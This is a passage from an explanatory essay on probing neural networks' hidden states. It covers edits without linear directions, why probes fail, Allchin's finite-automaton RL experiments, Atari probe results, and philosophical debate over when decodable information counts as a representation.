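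The paper's title overstates this result. Erasing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe found a direction that affects behaviour. But the probe's weights alone didn't identify the important features. The flips didn't make the model more honest. In one test with 800 statements, removing the features high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues tested mainly one model at one layer, so the percentages may not hold for other models or layers.

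### Editing without a direction

A gradient-boosted probe has no weight vector to erase from the hidden state or add to it. Its output is constant except for jumps at the trees' split thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. One could search for the smallest change to the hidden state that flips the probe's prediction, but that change might be too small to have much effect on the agent's own layers.

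The simplest substitute is to mask the units with the highest SHAP values, as in iSEE, but this has the same problems as the ranking. The difference between the average hidden states for "yes" and "no" gives a direction without a probe. This difference fails for concepts that depend only on a combination of units, like "door ahead" in the corridor, because the two averages can be identical.

For such concepts, one can train a small neural network on the same labels, or on the trees' predictions, and use its gradient to edit the hidden state. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that this works with any differentiable probe, but more powerful edits may cause more unintended changes. In Canby and colleagues' tests, gradient edits were more reliable than linear ones in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers. In the last layer, gradient edits scored 0.73 to 0.89 for changing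 the target property, but at most 0.40 for preserving the other property.

In the door example, any edit that changes "door ahead" must also change either the unit for the agent's side of the door or the unit for its heading. The researcher can only check that behaviour depends on the combination of the two, by flipping each unit separately and then both together. Flipping both should leave the agent's response to the door unchanged.

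Swapping hidden states between two matched runs, one with the mug in view earlier and one without, doesn't require a probe. Gradient-boosted trees are useful for checking edits made by other methods. If they can still predict the concept after linear erasure has reduced linear probes to chance accuracy, the information is still in the hidden state, so unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the agent wasn't using it.

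## What does a failed probe show?

Suppose a probe for "the key is in the north wing" does no better than always giving the more common answer. The agent may have no record of the key's location, but the score could also be low because the record is in another layer or because the probe was trained on too few examples to detect it.

| Why the score is low | How to check |
|---|---|
| The probe had too few examples | See whether accuracy is still rising with more episodes, and probe for something the network must hold |
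| The labels are wrong, or finer than the task needs | Compare them with replays, and merge or redefine the classes |
| The information is in a form the probe can't read | Try a more flexible probe, with a control task |
| The information is at another layer or time step | Probe every layer, and test each time step's probe on the other steps |
| The inputs don't reveal the concept, or the architecture can't store it | Train the same architecture directly on the labels |
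| The network could hold the information but doesn't | Rule out everything above |

### When the probe is at fault

In *Before the Choice*, a language model chose between two routes through a small graph described in words, and a probe had to name a place on the route not taken. The problems came in pairs of versions, and the probe named the right place in both versions for only 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple classifier that used the text and the model's choice. But the probe also couldn't reliably name places that the prompt stated explicitly, so its failure doesn't show whether the model represented the other route.

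A redesigned experiment added a positive control, a place on the *chosen* route that the probe had to identify at least 80% of the time. Its accuracy was 39.9% at first, which made the main result inconclusive, but rose to 88.6% with more data and a different layer. The probe for the unchosen route still scored only 52.1%, where guessing gives 50% (p = 0.18). The interval around that score is 48.0% to 55.7%, so the experiment is evidence against a strong signal that this probe could read, but not against a weak one.

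Probe accuracy also depends on the layer and time step in recurrent networks. Giulianelli and colleagues probed an LSTM language model's hidden states for the verb's number. On sentences the model got right, the probes averaged 74% accuracy on the first layer and 90% on the second. On sentences it got wrong, accuracy fell below chance after a misleading noun. They concluded that the information was gone, but a yes-or-no probe that is reliably wrong becomes accurate if its answers are reversed. The LSTM may well have stored the misleading noun's number rather than no number at all.

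More flexible probes help with unusual codes, such as the onion code in small GRUs, but no set of probes covers every possible code. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared several decoders on 72 combinations of language model and task. Five combinations could be decoded only with a small neural network. Every decoder failed on another five, although adding a vector to the activations could still steer the model on those tasks.

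### A task whose hidden state is known

Allchin designed an experiment that rules out most of these explanations. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them as symbols arrive. In the counting task described earlier, the automaton tracks *parity*, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A *modular counter* reads the symbols as a binary number and tracks the remainder after division by some $k$. Each new symbol $b$ doubles the number and adds $b$, so if the old remainder was $r$, the new one is the remainder of $2r + b$ after division by $k$.

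| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number so far | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Parity of the 1s | odd | odd | odd | even |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent, a GRU with 128 units, wins if the automaton ends in an accepting state, such as "even" or "remainder 0". At each step, there is a one-half probability that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent observes every symbol, the time remaining and whether it is in control, but never the automaton's state. The sequence of symbols determines that state exactly, so a probe can't fail because the agent lacked the information to work it out.

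Because the automaton is known, one can calculate the best possible chance of winning. If $V(q, r)$ is that chance from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $\delta(q,a)$ is the next state after symbol $a$, and $p$ is the probability that the agent is in control, then

$$V(q, r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_a\, V(\delta(q,a), r-1),$$

where $V(q, 0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. In parity with one step left, an agent in control always wins and a random symbol wins half the time, so the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It is 0.75 from both states, so having more steps left makes no difference. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the best achievable.

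### Training that leaves the state out

Allchin trained agents with A2C, a fairly weak reinforcement-learning method, and PPO, a stronger one. The table gives averages over five runs. Reward is shown as a share of the best achievable reward, and the probe's lead is how many percentage points more accurate it is than always guessing the most common class.

| | Parity, reward | Parity, probe's lead | Counter to 3, reward | Counter to 3, probe's lead |
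|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C | 0.66 | 1 | 0.51 | 2 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 13 | 0.96 | 34 |

With A2C, reward stayed at the random-play level and the probe at chance. PPO partly raised both, but its results varied a lot between runs. Allchin compares the probes' leads over the majority-class score with ceilings of about 46 and 60 points from networks trained directly on the state. This comparison understates PPO's result on the counter, because skilled play raises the majority-class score and leaves less room for a lead. Even agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the true state had leads of only 28 and 36 points, so PPO's 34 on the counter is nearly as large as could be expected.

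Training A2C for five times as long brought the counter's reward to 0.95 and the probe's lead to 34 points, so the earlier failure on the counter came from too little training. The extra training changed nothing on parity.

The difference may come from how reward reaches early decisions. In parity, one random symbol late in the episode makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about what the agent did before it, unless the agent reacts to that symbol. For an agent that doesn't yet react to later symbols, Allchin proved that the average learning signal for an action $s$ steps before the end is at most proportional to

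$$\bigl(p + (1-p)\,\sigma\bigr)^s,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity $\sigma$ is 0, so with $p = 0.5$ the bound shrinks to about a thousandth over ten steps. For a counter to 5, $\sigma$ is about 0.81, and 37% remains. The agent has to track the state to profit from its early actions, but it gets little reward for tracking the state until it does. This is a plausible mechanism rather than a proof that parity can't be learned, since PPO made some progress on it.

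### Eighty-six failures out of 103

Parity and the counter to 3 are *permutation automata*, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Old symbols therefore continue to affect the current state. By contrast, the state of a counter to 2 depends only on the last symbol, because a binary number is even exactly when it ends in 0.

To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each, for about 384,000 episodes per agent. Allchin counted an automaton as failing the state probe if its average recovery was below 0.5, where recovery is the fraction of the gap between the majority-class score and a perfect score that the probe closes.

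| | Failed the probe | State decodable, reward below 0.85 | State decodable, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 other automata | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A probe can fail here and still score above chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 cuts total failures from 106 to 86, so the state was partly decodable in some of these agents. The 83% failure rate also depends on how the set was put together, because the kind of permutation automaton expected to be hardest makes up only about 1% of suitable random automata. The contrast with the 40% rate for other automata is more useful than either figure alone.

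A supervised test makes these failures more informative than most. Allchin trained the same kind of GRU to predict the automaton's state from randomly generated symbols, with the correct state as the label. Its accuracy was close to 100%, even on sequences up to four times as long as those in training. So the inputs are sufficient to determine the state, and the architecture can store it. A plain transformer failed this test on parity, scoring 54% on longer sequences. If a transformer agent had failed the state probe on parity, the failure couldn't have been attributed to the reward, because the architecture might have been the cause.

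The supervised test doesn't show whether the probe works on agents, but other results do. The same probe found the state in agents trained with the extra state loss, and also after a small change to the environment. In a counter to 5, Allchin showed the agent an extra symbol that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. With the same architecture and no state labels, reward rose from about 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe's lead rose from about 15 points to 38.

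The labels don't seem to be too fine, either. An agent could play perfectly while ignoring the difference between two states that always call for the same actions and have the same chance of winning. Allchin merged such states and scored the probes again, and no automaton changed category. Nearly all the failures also remained when the probes were small neural networks. The agent might still encode the state in a way that neither kind of probe can read, or keep a simpler summary of the history that is good enough for its own imperfect policy.

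The supervised test can itself give a false negative. One automaton, with 20 states and ten symbols, checks the final digit of a product barcode. The GRU did poorly on it with 10,000 training samples and perfectly with 104,000. Stopping at 10,000 would have suggested that the GRU couldn't hold the state.

### Reward without the state, and the state without reward

Among the 153 automata, failing to encode the state usually went with poor reward. Only two of the 106 that failed the probe had a reward of 0.85 or more. Such exceptions are possible because an agent can often do well with a shortcut. For a counter to 7 with eight steps and the agent in control 80% of the time, Allchin calculated that remembering only the last symbol is enough to earn 71% of the best achievable reward, and remembering the last four is enough for 96%. An auditor who looked only at reward could easily mistake this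 for counting.

A probe can also succeed when the agent earns low reward. In a task where the sequence has to end in 1000, the probe's accuracy was 62 points above the majority-class baseline, but reward was only 0.41. On the barcode task, reward was also far below the best achievable, but the probe was at chance. Low reward alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent lacks the state or has it but plays badly.

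Saying that the agent represents the state may be too generous for the 1000 task. The state depends only on the last four symbols, and an untrained GRU retains traces of recent inputs, so the probe might have succeeded even if the agent had learned nothing about the task.

Allchin therefore tested whether agents use the decoded state. The test moved the hidden state along the probe's direction for a different automaton state and measured how often the agent's preferred action became the right one for that state. In seven agents trained with the extra state loss, this happened in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five agents that had to end the sequence in 101, where the state was decodable but control was poor, it happened in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Three of the five were above the random level. The other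 two were not, and may either not use the state or use a different direction from the probe's.

### Losing what the task doesn't need

A probe can also fail because training has removed the information. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst studied this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022). They trained recurrent networks to predict the long-run reward of each action and measured the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief state $b$.

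They couldn't compute this quantity directly, so they trained a second neural network, $T$, to tell real pairs of $h$ and $b$ from shuffled ones. For any $T$,

$$I(h; b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[e^{T(h,b)}\bigr].$$

A $T$ that ignores its inputs gives a bound of zero. Training raises the bound by giving real pairs higher scores than shuffled ones. Like a probe's loss, the bound can only underestimate the information, apart from sampling error.

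In one task, the agent moves along a corridor 50 steps long with a treasure to one side at the end. It learns which side at the start and has to remember it. There are 102 possible states, so a perfect memory would hold 6.67 bits of information about the belief. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits, so the estimator missed little. Most of those bits concern the agent's position along the corridor. The agent doesn't need its position to choose a direction, but it does need it to predict reward, because later rewards count for less.

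Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, information about the relevant variables generally rose and information about the irrelevant ones fell. In the corridor, both trends continued long after the GRU's policy was optimal. The BRC, another type of recurrent cell, was an exception in the corridor because it kept its irrelevant information. With four irrelevant variables, it failed to learn the task, and even the GRU still held more information about those variables than about the relevant ones at the end of training.

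The rise in relevant information shows that the estimator hadn't stopped working on trained networks. But part of the fall in irrelevant information may come from shorter episodes rather than forgetting. A better agent reaches the treasure sooner, so the irrelevant variables have less time to drift, and there is less information about them for the network to hold. Their standard deviation is about 7 after 50 steps and 12 after 150. Running early and late versions of each network on the same histories would show how much of the fall is due to forgetting.

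### The Atari agents

An early set of poor probe scores led to a stronger conclusion than it could support. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) used the game console's memory to label variables such as object positions in 22 games. An appendix reports results for linear probes on agents trained with PPO. These agents processed single images and had no recurrent memory. The table shows the probes' F1 scores.

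| Game | Agent's average game score | Majority class | Untrained network | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Average of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Anand and colleagues linked the low scores to earlier arguments that agents without a model of their environment struggle to encode high-level information about its state. They called the results preliminary and asked for more investigation.

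The caution was justified in Pong. A score of 21 is perfect, and an agent can hardly play perfectly without responding to the ball's position. But the probe had to pick each variable's exact value from 256 options, while the agent only needs to decide whether to move up or down. The probed layer feeds directly into the policy head, so it may contain little besides that decision, and the ball's position may still be readable from earlier layers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never earned any reward, so the low probe score can't show what successful training does.

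Later work suggests that the games aren't the obstacle. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), linear probes could read object positions and scores from networks trained to predict what happens next in Pong and Breakout, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Those networks have to track the ball to predict the next image, whereas a policy can discard anything that doesn't change its action.

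A low score on these labels also may not mean that an agent using the network will play badly. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several pre-trained image encoders on four games. The encoders' probe scores on the Atari labels had a rank correlation of 0.527 (p = 0.058) with how well agents using those encoders later played. For probes that predicted reward, the correlation was 0.782. The first correlation narrowly missed significance, so it is weak evidence for a link, but it doesn't show that there is no link.

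## When does decodable information count as a representation?

A hypothetical GRU agent has to reach a room behind a door, which is locked in half of its episodes. Near the start, the agent passes a lamp that is red if the door is locked and green if it is open. It then walks down a corridor, out of sight of the lamp and door, to a junction with a key to the left and the door to the right. At the junction, a linear probe on the hidden state predicts whether the door is locked with 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the current observation does no better than chance.

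Two researchers can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the agent represents the door as locked, because they mean different things by "represent". In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) lists at least four meanings, from a person's thoughts to any pattern of neural activity that varies with something of interest. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the scientific meanings by whether a state carries information, holds it in a usable form, or affects what the system does. They don't rank these meanings, and they doubt that even their own group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists could agree on one.

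### Information, use and function

On the loosest view, a state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A narrower view requires that a simple decoder can extract the information. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes two neuroscientists who call a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activities can read it out. The definition of knowledge used for the Capture the Flag agent is similar. By this standard, the probe's success is enough to show that the agent represents the lock. The definition suits someone who wants to train a second network on the agent's memory, since the second network can use the information whether or not the agent did.

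On the use view, the information must also affect what the system does, in a way that fits its content. Yetman quotes Cao's *Putting Representations to Use* (2022), which says that changing a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given what it supposedly represents. If pushing the hidden state towards "locked" only made the agent walk more slowly, the state would affect behaviour, but probably not as a record of the lock. But the effect can be internal. Baker and colleagues count information as represented when a working-memory system holds it, even if it never leads to an action. *Before the Choice* makes a similar distinction for language models, separating information about a possible future from the computation that produces it and from its influence on the model's choice.

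The strictest view counts a state as a representation only if its function is to carry the information, which makes it possible for the state to be wrong. A fuel gauge that shows a full tank when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to show the fuel level. The depth of a puddle usually reflects how much it has rained, but a puddle filled from a bucket isn't wrong about the rain, because it doesn't have the function of indicating rainfall.

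Information by itself doesn't allow for misrepresentation. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses, a state can carry the information that the door is locked only if the door is locked. Mutual information doesn't account for misrepresentation either. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system carries as much information about the object as before, yet it seems natural to say that it misrepresents where the object is.

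For a trained agent, the function could come from training. Harding describes a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which a state represents something if the information it carries helps explain how the system performs a task that it learned or was selected for. If reward shaped the agent's memory to track the lock because tracking it saved time, the memory would represent the lock under this theory.

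The answer is less clear for networks like those in which Hennig and colleagues fixed the recurrent weights at random and trained only the output layer. Harding notes that some theories of function emphasise the part of the system that produces a state, and others the part that consumes it. A consumer-based theory could count the hidden states in those networks as representations, because the output layer was trained to rely on them. A producer-based theory would have more trouble doing so, because nothing had shaped the hidden states to carry the decodable information.

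### What decoding shows about brains

Neuroscientists had this dispute before AI researchers did, because they have long trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. Ritchie and colleagues criticise the "decoder's dictum", the principle that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. The usual argument for the dictum is that later neurons combine their inputs roughly linearly, so they could extract whatever information a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the experimental conditions, including differences that the brain ignores.

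Their best example is visual motion. In one brain-imaging study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area MT (also called V5). Yet MT specialises in motion, and most of its cells encode direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. A bias in how the earlier area responds seems to explain the difference, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy gives the wrong answer. Decoding can also miss information that is present, as when a classifier couldn't identify individual faces from brain images of a macaque area whose single neurons strongly encode them.

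Part of this argument doesn't apply to artificial agents, because a researcher can read every unit of a GRU exactly, while a brain scanner averages over many neurons. But a linear probe on a GRU, like one on brain data, can use any weights that predict the label, including weights unrelated to those in the policy head.

Decoding is still partial evidence. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the agent uses information about the lock at the junction. If it does, a linear probe would succeed 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the probe might still succeed 60% of the time, because the lamp leaves a trace in memory. Success would then raise the probability of use from 50% to only 61%, while failure would lower it to 11%. With these invented figures, a probe is better at ruling out use than at establishing it, though the 95% assumes that the probe rarely misses information that is present.

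Ritchie and colleagues think decoding is more convincing when it predicts behaviour in detail. In one study they describe, people sorted objects by shape. A classifier could decode the shape category from early visual areas whether the person answered correctly or not, but from a later area only when the answer was correct. This suggests that the answers depended on the later area. Ritchie and colleagues don't think such a link is enough, because an area's information may only correlate with the information that drives the answer.

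They see more promise in two studies in which people categorised an object faster when the brain activity it evoked was further from the classifier's decision boundary. An agent has no reaction time, but a researcher could test whether the probe's output predicts the agent's probability of turning left, using only episodes where the door is locked. Because the lock doesn't vary across these episodes, it can't explain a correlation between the two.

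### Harding's three criteria

Harding wrote for language networks, but the criteria apply to any network that has an internal state and a task. Each comes with a test:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the property. The test is whether a probe predicts the property on new data.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform the task. The researcher edits the state so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give about the same output. If performance falls, the network was using the information.
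- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong about the property. The researcher edits the state so that the probes' predictions move closer to the truth, again leaving other properties alone. If performance improves, the state had misrepresented the property.

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may be treating "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving its state towards "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

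The network may not decode the property the way a given probe does, so Harding requires an edit to work on every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. Control tasks help choose these probes by ruling out those that can memorise labels, which the later layers presumably don't do.

### Fetching a key for an open door

Suppose the lamp is reliable, but in 10% of episodes the agent's memory of it flips in the corridor. The table compares two invented agents over 1,000 episodes. Agent A chooses its route from the state that the probe reads. Agent B chooses its route from a second record of the lamp, which also fails 10% of the time, independently of the first.

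| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe is correct | 90% | 90% |
| Agent takes the right route | 90% | 90% |
| Door open, probe reads "locked": agent fetches the key | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Door locked, probe reads "open": agent goes straight to the door | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The averages are identical. In most episodes the door, the probe and the agent's route all agree, so the route could depend on the probed state or on any other accurate record of the lamp. When the door is open but the probe reads "locked", the two explanations predict different routes. Agent A goes to fetch a key, as if the door were locked. Agent B usually walks straight to the door, so the mistake is in a record that it doesn't act on.

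Higher probe accuracy wouldn't help here, and for agent A it would be a bad sign. Agent A takes the wrong route in 10% of episodes, so a probe that was right about the lamp 99% of the time couldn't be decoding the state that determines the route, and would have to be decoding a more accurate record of the lamp that the agent doesn't use.

The error cases are still only correlational evidence. If an agent misread the lamp at the start, every later copy of that information would be wrong, including copies the policy never reads. Harding's test for misrepresentation can distinguish the copies the policy uses from those it doesn't. At the junction, the researcher takes the episodes where the door is open but the probe reads "locked", and edits the state to "open". If the agent now goes straight to the door, the edited state caused the mistake. If it still fetches the key, it is probably acting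 on another copy, or the edit failed. Harding warns that making this edit by copying in the hidden state from an episode with a green lamp assumes that the copied state is accurate.

In the reverse error, the door is open and the probe reads "open", but the agent fetches the key anyway. The agent may have the right memory but use it badly, which Baker and colleagues call "misuse".

Yetman uses similar cases to argue against Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, but someone whose map is right only about the highways will still get around well by highway.

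That is true, but the criterion requires only that a representation *could* be wrong, and the second map is wrong about the side streets. The argument is a stronger objection to Harding's test. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve a trip by highway, so the test wouldn't detect the error. Similarly, correcting the agent's memory of the lock won't change its performance if the goal isn't behind the door.

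### When the memory holds a probability

Fetching an unneeded key can also be a sensible choice. Suppose going to a locked door and coming back for the key wastes 20 steps, while fetching the key for an open door wastes 8. If the agent's probability that the door is locked is $p$, the expected waste is $20p$ steps for going straight to the door and $8(1-p)$ for fetching the key first. Fetching the key is better when $p$ is above 2/7 (about 0.29), so an agent with $p = 0.4$ should fetch it even though the door is probably open.

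A probability of 0.4 that the door is locked is wrong only if, over many episodes, the door is locked much more or less often than 40% of the time. The probe's probabilities can't show whether the agent's estimate is wrong, because training fits them to the true labels whatever the agent's estimate is. The agent's choices are more informative. If the key is moved so that an unneeded trip wastes 16 steps, the agent should start fetching it at a probability of about 0.44 instead of 0.29.

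Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a state in a language model would need in order to count as a belief. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Probabilities should do well on a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates.
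- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together logically and survive rephrasing.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work across subjects.
- **Use.** The state should guide what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of why accuracy isn't enough. Some probes for whether a language model takes a statement to be true were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. So the probes weren't detecting truth in general.

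For the agent, coherence would mean that a probe for "the door is locked" and a probe for "the door will open without a key" give opposite answers. Uniformity would mean that one probe works for both the front door and the cellar door. An agent that stores the two locks along unrelated directions would fail uniformity, though it might still represent each lock. Yetman similarly argues that these standards describe one kind of representation rather than representation in general.

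### The lock, the lamp or the turn?

Even agent A might not represent the *lock*. In ordinary episodes, a locked door goes with a red lamp and usually with a left turn, so the probed state could stand for any of the three. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because the two number systems, though different, map onto each other systematically. A probe labelled "locked" could likewise succeed on a state that records the lamp's colour.

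Tests in new situations can distinguish between the things the hidden state might stand for. For each possibility, the table shows what the probe should output after a red lamp.

| Situation | "The lamp was red" | "The door is locked" | "Turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hears the door being unlocked | locked | open | open |
| The agent sees that the key is now to the right and the door to the left | locked | locked | open |

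In the second situation, an agent seeking the key plans to turn right, as it normally does when the door is open. If its hidden state represents the planned turn, the probe would therefore output "open".

Yetman's conditions favour this kind of test. The information must enable *robust* behaviour, which survives small changes in circumstances, including changes the system never meets. Yetman also wants a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks, where Harding ties it to one, just as a map of Toronto helps with any trip in the city.

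The agent can pass these tests only if it has learned what the sound of a lock means and that keys can move. If lamp, lock and left turn always occurred together in training, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. Biologists have a similar problem with frogs. They have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark moving spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but according to Baker and colleagues, researchers still disagree about whether the region's content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object".

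### Are the standards too strict?

Harding's test for use requires an edit that changes information about the lock and nothing else. In a distributed network, where each unit contributes to many concepts, such an edit may not exist. A GRU with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than 512 concepts, each along its own direction, some of those directions must overlap. A critic could say that no realistic network will ever pass the test.

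Harding treats representation as a matter of degree. The researcher controls for properties that matter to rival explanations, such as the key's location and the planned turn, and compares the edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

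This seems a good answer, because the objection is to how exact the test can be, not to the criteria. The criteria don't require a single "lock unit", since a pattern across all 512 units can carry information, affect behaviour and be wrong. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, goes further and argues that one network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats, so a failure to find one kind doesn't rule out the others.

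The use requirement can be too strict in another way. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone and can't use the memory until they learn the language. Similarly, an agent might remember that the door is locked while its goal is elsewhere. Editing that memory would have no effect, but if the agent would use it once the goal moved behind the door, it would be odd to conclude that the agent doesn't represent the lock. Yetman's emphasis on what a system *would* do handles this case better than a test on a single task. To test for such use, the researcher should edit the memory in episodes where the goal moves behind the door partway through.

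### Does "represents" add anything?

Some philosophers doubt that representational content explains anything. Yetman quotes William Ramsey's complaint that if every causally relevant state counts as a representation, the theory that minds work by representing things becomes "utterly vacuous". Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, holds that the physical states are real but that their content is assigned for pragmatic reasons. On this view, the agent's hidden state is real, and researchers interpret it as "the door is locked" because that description is useful.

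*Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, a 2025 defence of content, illustrates Egan's argument with a neural state that a scientist describes as representing a face. The scientist could have written "two dots above a curved line", which correlates with the state just as well. On Egan's account, the scientist chose "face" only because readers find it more intuitive.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content, because scientists' interpretive practices also help to pick out which physical states matter. They suspect that Egan's view may turn out to be pragmatism about both, a position they attribute to Cao. Probing has the same problem, because a researcher finds the "lock direction" in a hidden state by training on labels for the lock, and training on different labels would have produced a different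 direction.

Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, raise the possibility that the word "representation" is useful *because* it is unclear. Like "gene", it lets people in different fields talk without first agreeing on a definition. But its unclear meaning can also mislead readers. Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference. Some thought of representations as states that a system uses, but in their papers they applied the word to states that a system merely could use. Nobody used a stricter sense in their papers than the one they had in mind. A reader who sees "the agent represents the lock" in a paper therefore can't assume that anyone has tested whether the agent uses the information.

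For the agent at the junction, "decodable and used" covers most of what a researcher needs, especially if "used" means that behaviour changes as the concept predicts. But in ordinary episodes the phrase is equally true of the lock, the red lamp and the left turn. A researcher who says that the agent represents the *lock* is predicting what it will do when it hears the door being unlocked or finds the key on the other side. If the agent behaves as predicted, Egan is wrong to treat "locked" as merely the most convenient description. If nobody has run such a test, "decodable and used" is more accurate.
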